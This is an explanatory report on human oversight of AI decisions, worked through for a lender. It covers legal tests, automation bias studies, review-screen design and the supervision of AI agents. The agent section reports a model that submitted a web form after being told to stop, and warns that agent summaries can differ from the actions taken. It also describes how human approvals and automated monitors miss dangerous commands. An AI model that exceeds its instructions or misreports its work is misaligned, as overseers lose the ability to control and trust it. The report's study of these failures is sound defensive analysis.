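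Taft, Stettinius & Hollister sets out the three parts of California's test, all of which a reviewer must satisfy. An officer who understands the score and has full authority to change the result still fails if they look only at the score. Federal privacy law takes much of the lender's loan data outside California's rules, so the test may matter more when the lender uses AI to hire staff.

Colorado's test starts with the output's influence on a decision, then turns to the role of the person making it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by recommending a result. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the rules adopted in November add three situations in which an output may have material influence: the decision-maker reviews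 the output; the output filters, organises or narrows what the decision-maker considers; or the output produces the decision without meaningful human involvement. An officer who reads "refuse" on the screen before deciding is in the first situation.

The statute excludes tools that staff use solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. A tool that condenses bank statements could therefore fall outside the statute, but it would lose that exclusion if it also suggested whether to lend. It is less clear what an organisation must show to prove that a person decided independently, and Barnes & Thornburg expect enforcement to settle this. Until then, the lender is safer if it treats every recommendation shown to its officers as covered.

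Colorado's standard for human review, shown in the table, applies when a refused applicant asks for reconsideration. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The lender has good reason to train its everyday reviewers to the same standard, because they would do better work and any of them who had not handled the original application could reconsider it.

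### What training must contain

The legal lists outline what the lender's training should cover but give little guidance on how to teach it. A lecture on automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Sterz and colleagues note that researchers have found inconsistent benefits from training overseers, and Gaube and colleagues warn that explaining a system's output does not guarantee that people understand it. Training should therefore have officers practise the job on past files with known answers.

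For the lender, a first day of training could cover these subjects:

- what the score predicts, over what period, and what it leaves out;
- the errors the system made in the lender's own test, with the files in which officers followed them;
- how to reject or change a recommendation, and how long that takes on the real screen;
- which faults to report beyond the single file, to whom, and by when;
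- what the lender may not take into account, such as an applicant's sex or religion.

Training five officers for eight hours each would take 40 hours of staff time and cost $1,200. Under rule A, the narrower of the two referral rules, officers see 360 wrong recommendations a month. If training raised the share they correct by one percentage point, they would prevent 3.6 more wrong decisions a month. That would be worth $1,440, so the training would pay for itself in the first month.

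But the same officers see 1,640 correct recommendations. If training only made them more suspicious of the system and they wrongly changed another 1% of these, the lender would lose $6,560 a month. Officers need practice in recognising when the system is right, so the training files should include plenty of correct recommendations that look odd. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of effective oversight "synergy", in which people correct the system's errors and leave its good outputs alone.

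To keep officers from losing skill as they come to rely on the system, the lender could have each officer decide ten applications a month without it and compare the results with those from the officer's first months. At 12 minutes each, the ten applications take two hours. The analyst and the head of lending need different practice, such as an annual exercise in which they suspend the system and test the plan for working without it.

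Staff outside these roles need some training too. Barnes & Thornburg warn that recruiters and managers may use public tools such as ChatGPT on their own initiative, leaving an employer with legal duties it doesn't know about. If an officer at the lender pastes an application into a chatbot and asks whether to approve it, the officer has added a second AI system to the decision that nobody has tested or is monitoring.

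Article 4 of the AI Act, a wider provision on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI. The EU amended the article in 2026, so the lender should check any policy based on the original wording against the current text. The separate duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems is in Article 26.

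### Who takes the blame

Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats, citing the work of the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In a 2019 paper, Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it and were only the nearest human to the failure. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it.

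Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. These conditions can help distinguish fair blame from unfair blame. An officer who had 12 minutes, the payslip on screen and full authority but never opened the file can fairly be held responsible for a wrong refusal. If the lender had cut the time to four minutes and hidden the payslip behind three menus, most of the responsibility would belong to whoever made those choices.

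Overseers also have reason to fear blame for disagreeing with a system. *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that researchers tested malpractice scenarios on mock juries and found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a lawsuit. The article links this risk to a common assumption that AI is never wrong.

Mock verdicts don't cost anyone money, so real juries may decide differently, and few loan officers will ever face a jury. But in any workplace, people are likely to judge overrides from an unrepresentative selection. People sue after something has gone wrong, so a jury sees the overrides that harmed a patient and never the ones that spared a patient an unnecessary operation. A manager who looks into an override only after a complaint has the same problem.

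Fear of blame can lead an officer to follow a recommendation that is probably wrong. Suppose an officer thinks a recommendation has a 60% chance of being wrong. If both kinds of mistake cost the lender $400, the officer should override it. But if the officer expects a wrong override to bring three times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, overriding is safer for the officer only when the chance of error is above 75%, so the officer will follow the system. In 40 such cases a month, following the system produces 24 wrong decisions and overriding it produces 16, so the fear of blame costs the lender $3,200 a month.

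### Making it safe to override

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). It also wants hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular AI product to be held responsible for the harmful errors that result. The association represents doctors, who would benefit, but the second proposal follows a sound principle, since an organisation that makes a tool compulsory has more control over the risk than the staff who must use it. The first proposal could give doctors another reason not to disagree with a tool if using it "as intended" came to mean following it.

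A deployer can act without waiting for legislation, and the lender can start by changing which files its managers check. Under rule A, if officers correct 70% of the wrong recommendations in the queue and wrongly override 1% of the right ones, they make 124 mistakes a month: 108 wrong acceptances and 16 wrong overrides. Managers who check only overrides will miss all 108 wrong acceptances. Officers will also notice that every mistake their managers raise is an override, and conclude that accepting the recommendation is safer for them. The lender should check a random sample of both acceptances and overrides, and judge each decision by what the file showed at the time, not by how the loan turned out.

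Overriding a recommendation should also take no more effort than accepting it. If an officer can accept with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject, the software discourages disagreement. The lender could ask for one sentence of reasons in either case. It should also review its productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues note can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. A target for the number of files closed per day does this even if it doesn't mention the system.

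The lender should promise staff in writing that it will not discipline an officer for an override that turns out to be wrong if the officer considered the evidence and gave a reason, and that it will deal with any complaint in its own name. Mondaq (2026) reports that an interim draft of Colorado's rules from October 2026 similarly required protection from steering or retaliation for people who carry out human reviews. The promise shouldn't cover officers who reject recommendations without opening the file. Careless overrides harm applicants too, and an officer who makes many of them needs retraining or a different job.

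## Designing the review so that errors are caught

A loan officer with the time and authority to override a recommendation still has to notice that it is wrong. In the lender's test with past files, 60 files had wrong recommendations. Officers decided 42 of these correctly without seeing the recommendation, but only 30 when they saw it. The design of the review can prevent some of these additional errors, although the evidence for several popular remedies is weak.

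### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. A loan officer makes an error of commission if they refuse a loan because the system recommends refusal, even though a payslip in the file proves that the income is sufficient. They make an error of omission if they overlook a forged bank statement because the system raised no warning. The tendency is partly reasonable, because if 94% of recommendations are right, an officer who trusts them will usually be right too.

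Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In the lender's monthly random sample of 200 unreferred applications, about six contain a wrong recommendation. An officer who reads 40 of these files will come across roughly one error, and attention tends to fade over a long run of correct recommendations. The lender can make errors less rare by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the queue.

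Attention is useless if the reviewer has nothing to check the output against, as when the screen shows an income figure without the payslip.

Text from a language model is especially hard to check because wrong passages read as smoothly as right ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make the output seem more credible. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors might have found more.

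Training does not reliably solve the problem. Ashoo also describes a randomised trial of doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received error-prone recommendations could consult standard medical references, but they reached 76% accuracy, compared with 90% in the control group.

### An AI system that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a system begins to fail. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system, and told them that it had been 96% accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, and finally none.

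In the first block, participants who had seen the AI's answers were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 58% of the time. Only two answers were possible, so they gave the AI's wrong answer for the other 42% of recordings. Half the participants also classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings do not explain the decline.

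Without prompting, only 12.5% of participants reported that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% did. Participants' confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

The experiment probably exaggerates some difficulties and leaves out others. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had almost no information about the patient beyond the recording, whereas a doctor in a clinic could do further examinations. Real systems rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. In the last block, each sound also came with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning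 sign, so the effect of the mismatch can't be separated from the effect of the wrong answers. On the other hand, participants could replay every recording as often as they liked, which doctors in a busy clinic can't do.

### How a wrong label produces its own support

Feedback on results should help people discover that a system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave such feedback to 223 doctors in two experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug had the same effect on both groups.

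| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "high sensitivity" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Their rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
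| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels and still believed them after 60 results. In the second experiment, they also rated a useless drug as moderately effective.

The labels could seem right because doctors treated more of the patients labeled "high sensitivity." In the first experiment, an average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients with that label and 17 of the other 30. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A doctor who compared those totals would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients correctly, but the difference came entirely from the doctor's own choices about whom to treat. The fair comparison is between the treated patients in each group, and 70% of them recovered in both.

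Vinas and colleagues invented the disease and gave the doctors no other facts about the patients. They also did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors normally have good reason to follow an established classification, so some of the difference in treatment may have been sensible caution. The ratings at the end are harder to defend, because by then the doctors had seen the evidence.

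Loan officers get even less feedback. If they refuse everyone the system labels risky, they never find out which of those applicants would have repaid.

### Staff who did catch errors

Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate, with the help of a tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. The riskiest calls are labeled "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. After the tool went live in 2016, a technical fault made some of its inputs wrong, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low.

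In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at catching errors when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the families they investigated whose risk had been underestimated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so staff's suspicions were often justified.

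De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that features of the job may explain the result. Staff heard what the caller reported and could look up the family in the county's own records, which held the correct information even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. In the two experiments on doctors, participants had little or nothing beyond the AI's answer and the test material.

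The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these features mattered. Many of the errors in the scores were also small. Staff corrected individual cases, but this did not expose the fault behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

Some clinical results are also reassuring. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and adopting the wrong output did harm in only 12 of those. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts changed their assessment to match the AI in 67 of 560 cases, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did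 not make such changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers often miss errors, a law that requires a reviewer may do harm by making a poor system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which compares the tasks that 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals assign to people with research on what people can do.

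Green concludes that most evidence is against the policies. People follow wrong outputs, and they often make decisions worse when they override a system. American judges who receive risk scores frequently detain defendants whom the tool recommends releasing, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Green argues that an ineffective safeguard is worse than an obvious lack of one, because it gives officials a reason to adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected and shifts the blame for its errors from the people who chose it to the staff who use it.

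Green cites a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany sentences judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentencing, the score has to change some sentences, and then its accuracy matters a great deal.

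Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before starting. If staff would need to override a system often, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

One reply is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary which argues that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The Allegheny study, which Green acknowledges as an exception, partly supports this reply. But most of Schlicker and colleagues' participants did not notice that the system was failing, even though they had unlimited replays and complete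 freedom to disagree. Good working conditions are necessary, but providing them does not prove that reviewers catch errors.

Even a good system makes mistakes that a person can see. The lender's system is right 94% of the time, and the formula for the value of review shows that skilled officers can still improve on it. If officers often override the system on one type of application, the lender may have reason to fix it for that type, but the overrides are a poor reason to abandon it everywhere.

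Green's argument is most convincing against rules that an organisation can satisfy just by putting a person in the process. It is much weaker where the organisation has measured how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce. The lender has no public body to approve its plans, but it can meet Green's demand for evidence by testing its officers before launch.

### Forming a view before seeing the output

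A popular way to catch errors is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes reviewers think the case through. Reviewers can then compare the two answers, and a disagreement should prompt a closer look.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* describes an experiment in which trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to copy a misleading one and more often gave the answer that experts preferred. Earlier research on cognitive forcing was also favourable.

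Schlicker and colleagues expected the same result but did not find it. Overall, participants who classified the sound first did no better than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, those who classified first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, delaying the advice could reduce reliance on wrong answers, but people also rejected, or never saw, more of the right ones, and overall accuracy did not change.

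Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 doctors to compare seeing the AI's analysis before answering with seeing it afterwards. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. Both groups scored higher than doctors using conventional references, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

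People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may still give it up easily, and they are often right to do so. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed images before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the two disagreed, the doctors switched to the AI's answer 79% of the time. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

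The type of first answer may explain part of the conflict. The trainee teachers had to choose a plan and a rationale, and could compare the recommendation with the facts of the scenario. The heart-sound participants gave a one-word answer and could only replay the same recording. If this explanation is right, the lender should ask officers to record facts they can check, such as monthly income, not just "approve" or "refuse". But none of these studies compared the two kinds of first answer, so the lender needs to test the idea on its own files.

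Having officers answer first would cost the lender little. Doctors who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial took about a minute longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. An extra minute on each of the lender's 2,000 referred applications would add 33 hours and $1,000 a month, which the lender would recover by preventing three more wrong decisions. The gain would be smaller if officers rejected correct recommendations because they clung to a first impression.

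In Everett and colleagues' study, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers influenced its analysis. The lender should therefore run its system before an officer enters anything, and keep the officer's notes out of the input.

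### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

The experimental evidence is mostly against using explanations to reduce automation bias, though many products explain their recommendations and *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, recommends "explainability dashboards" for this purpose. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

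An explanation such as "refused because of low income" sounds equally plausible whether the system read the payslip correctly or not. It becomes useful when it gives the officer a value to check, such as "monthly income used: $800". The cancer study cites research showing that telling people what to do biases their decisions more than describing the evidence does. This is another reason to replace "refuse" with "13% risk of default on $12,000 over 24 months".

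The lender could try to direct officers' attention by showing them the system's uncertainty. Schlicker and colleagues recommend showing uncertainty but did not test it, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit on average across the experiments they pooled. A confidence figure helps only if it tends to be low when the system is wrong. The lender's system estimates a 40% default risk for applicants whose weekly pay it has misread, and an officer would take that figure as a clear refusal. The lender already uses uncertainty to choose which applications to refer, which probably does more good than showing it to officers.

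### Source documents

The Allegheny result suggests that officers should have the original documents, but links to sources can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after reading an AI system's answer with citations. They also rated whether each cited source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

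Citations that seemed to support the AI helped the doctors accept good advice, but also made them much less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched in 77% of cases if at least one source seemed to support the AI, and in 34% if none did. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases without such a source, but in only eight of 23 cases with one.

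These last figures come from only 48 decisions. The doctors also judged the sources themselves, and those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the result shows why a citation protects against errors less than it appears to. The system chose the source, so the reader sees a passage that fits the answer and may never see one that contradicts it.

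For the lender, this means opening the whole payslip and bank statement next to the output. A highlighted line could correctly show a missed payment in March, but the next page could show that the bank reversed the charge because of its own error. The officer should read the documents before seeing which lines the system relied on.

### Second readers and written reasons

A second officer can catch errors that the first one missed, but adds less if the two do not judge independently, as with the two checks on a face match. Suppose each officer alone catches 70% of wrong recommendations. If their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 91%. But if the same misleading output sways them both, and the second officer catches only 30% of the errors that the first missed, together they would catch 79%. The second officer should therefore not see the first one's decision, and a senior officer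 should settle any disagreement. A second reading costs another $6 per case, which is easier to justify for large loans than for every referral.

Only indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to give written reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable to others reduced automation bias, but typing a sentence into a form makes them only mildly accountable. Many procedures require reasons only when someone disagrees with the system. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of AI for prostate scans, a user who finds an output inconsistent with the scan sends the case to a radiologist and documents why.

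The lender requires officers to write a sentence explaining their decision whether they agree or disagree with the system, so that agreeing is no easier. The sentence has to name a fact from the file. "Agree with system" would not count, but "two missed rent payments since June" would. If an officer enters the same sentence in 30 files, the risk analyst can see that the field has become a formality.

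### Whether people lose the skill to check

Reviewers who rely on a system for years may lose the ability to judge a case without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 28 years.

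The fall may have other causes. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, and the two groups differed in some respects. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that changes over time or between seasons could have contributed.

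Later findings have been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. A modest loss of skill remains possible, because the estimates are imprecise and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

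A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance when they did colonoscopies without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved. But the study took place at one centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

Together, these results make a rapid loss of skill look less likely than the Polish figures suggested, at least among trained specialists. They do not cover people who learn the job with AI from the start. The Allegheny screeners had practised without a tool, whereas a new loan officer may never do so. The lender should have new officers decide past applications without the AI's recommendations until their accuracy matches that of experienced colleagues.

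### The lender's review screen

On the lender's screen, an officer sees the applicant's documents before the system's output, and enters figures before entering a decision.

| Field | What the officer sees or does |
|---|---|
| 1. Request | Sees the amount, the term and the monthly instalment |
| 2. Documents | Opens the full payslips, bank statements and credit file, plus notes of any phone calls |
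| 3. Officer's figures | Enters monthly income, regular outgoings and the amount left over |
| 4. System's figures | Sees the values the system used beside the officer's own, with any difference above 10% marked |
| 5. Output | Reads "13% risk of default within 24 months on $12,000 over 24 months; the lender's limit is 10%" |
| 6. Main factors and limits | Sees what raised or lowered the estimate, what it leaves out, and any known weakness that applies to this file |
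| 7. Decision | Chooses between approving, offering a different loan, asking for a document and refusing, with no option selected in advance |
| 8. Reason | Writes one sentence that names a fact from the file, whatever the decision |
| 9. Possible fault | Ticks a box if the same error could affect other applicants, which sends the file to the risk analyst |

The system's figures and output stay hidden until the officer has completed field 3. The officer can then correct earlier entries, but the software keeps the originals so that the analyst can see how often officers change a correct figure to match the system's.

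The lender leaves the system's overall accuracy off the screen, because "94% accurate" is little help in judging the file in front of the officer and could discourage the officer from disagreeing with the system. It also leaves off whether the application came from the referral rule or the random sample. Only 3% of recommendations in the sample are wrong, so officers who knew that a file came from it would have less reason to read it closely.

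Suppose an officer opens a file from the random sample, and the system has estimated a 40% risk of default for that applicant. The payslip shows $800 a week, so the officer enters a monthly income of $3,467 in field 3. Field 4 then shows that the system used $800 a month and marks the difference. The officer approves the loan, writes "payslip is weekly, not monthly" as the reason, and ticks the last box so that the analyst can search for other applicants with the same kind of payslip.

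## Overseeing AI agents that take actions

The lender's system for loan applications only makes recommendations, so an officer can catch a mistake before it affects anyone. Suppose the lender also wants an AI agent to handle its customer correspondence. The agent reads each email, finds the customer's account, looks up the answer, writes a reply, sends it and updates the record. By the time an employee sees a mistake, the customer may already have acted on it.

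The lender receives 4,000 customer emails a month, and the agent takes about eight steps to deal with each one. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are unrelated, it gets all eight right for about 92% of emails (0.99⁸). That leaves about 310 emails a month with at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes will be trivial, such as a misfiled note, but the lender cannot take back a bank statement sent to the wrong person. The agent also works at night, so it can repeat a mistake many times before the office opens.

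Testing before launch covers less of an agent's behaviour than of a scoring system's. The lender can compare a risk score with a known answer. With agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take, because developers design them to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing long sequences also takes far more resources than testing single answers. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it is working.

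### Where a person can step in

A person can get involved at five points, and different mistakes get past each of them.

| Point of involvement | What a person can catch | What a person can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Granting permissions before the agent starts | Kinds of action the agent should never take | A harmful use of a permitted action |
| Approving a plan | A wrong aim or method, before anything has happened | Departures from the plan, and problems that appear only along the way |
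| Approving each action | A single harmful step | Harm from several steps that each look routine |
| Watching and interrupting | An agent that is going off course | Steps too fast to follow, and work done while nobody is watching |
| Inspecting the finished work | Errors in the result, and patterns across many cases | Nothing visible in the records, but the harm may be impossible to undo |

Suppose the lender has two customers called Maria Lopez, and one of them emails to give a new email address and ask for a statement. The agent enters the address on the other woman's account, then sends that account's statement to the new address. A clerk who approves each action separately sees an ordinary change of address and, a minute later, an ordinary statement going to the address on file. The clerk would be much more likely to notice the mix-up if the customer's email and both actions appeared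 together.

An agent's plans and reports can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also warn that an agent's summary of its work can differ from what it did, so reviewers should compare the summary with the log of actions.

Permissions work without anyone watching while the agent acts, but only if software enforces them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which staff at the AI company Anthropic told a model to stop before the final submission of a web form. It submitted several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. Software that blocked all submissions would have prevented the mistake, because it wouldn't have relied on the model to judge which click was final.

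### How well people check single actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before running a command that could have side effects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% figure does not prove that users were careless. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done another way, not because they found a danger in it. Still, they know what they asked for and can judge a plan against it, while a single technical command gives them much less information to judge it by.

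To find out whether people were checking permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a separate AI model assesses each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only six that the automated check let through, so using both would have stopped 943. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. The automated check did equally well throughout.

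The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed nothing could go wrong. People protecting their own work might do better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different stages. Fatigue or habit is a likely explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

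The test used only dangerous commands, so it measured a catch rate but not how often the automated check would block harmless work. Anthropic also sells the product, and fewer interruptions make it more attractive. These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap. But Anthropic's own manual approvals performed badly in the test, and people would have to do several times better on their own projects to close the gap.

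Weaker evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

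By June 2026, 62% of users had already avoided the prompts at some point, either by turning off the permission checks or by telling the software to stop asking about system commands. When a safeguard annoys people this much, they may turn it off themselves without any manager deciding to remove it.

Anthropic began making the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers in August. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The check should never approve certain actions, such as sending confidential data outside the organisation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

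The lender cannot assume that an automated check would stop 89% of its own agent's mistakes. A check that catches a command to delete a database may miss a polite email offering a customer a payment holiday that the lender does not grant. The lender would have to write its own rules for the check and test them on its own correspondence.

### From approving to watching

If people are poor at approving actions one by one, they may do better by watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that experienced users move in this direction. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn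 is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it needs correcting. Anthropic therefore argues against laws that would require human approval of every action, which it says would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It would prefer rules based on whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene.

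However, interruptions are an uncertain sign of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions whether or not anyone is looking for danger.

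An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions can draw a person's attention to doubtful cases without requiring them to approve routine ones. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and it has no reason to ask when it is confident but wrong, such as when it has chosen the wrong Maria Lopez.

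Watching also works better for software than for letters, because a programmer can usually run the agent's code and fix it before release. In Anthropic's wider sample of agents' actions, nearly half of which involved software, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the lender's agent would do in about one step out of eight. If a clerk interrupts a minute late, the message will often have already been sent.

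### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic than Anthropic about how overseeing agents affects people. They argue that the work weakens the abilities it requires. The user has to get a job done while judging whether each step is safe, following a complex plan, and reading dense text that appears faster than anyone can absorb it. Under that load, people start to approve steps by habit. They may also lose skill from lack of practice, which leaves them poorly prepared to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

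The paper adds that training could make this problem worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including their approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make later users less careful, and their approvals would be an even worse guide to whether the agent had acted correctly.

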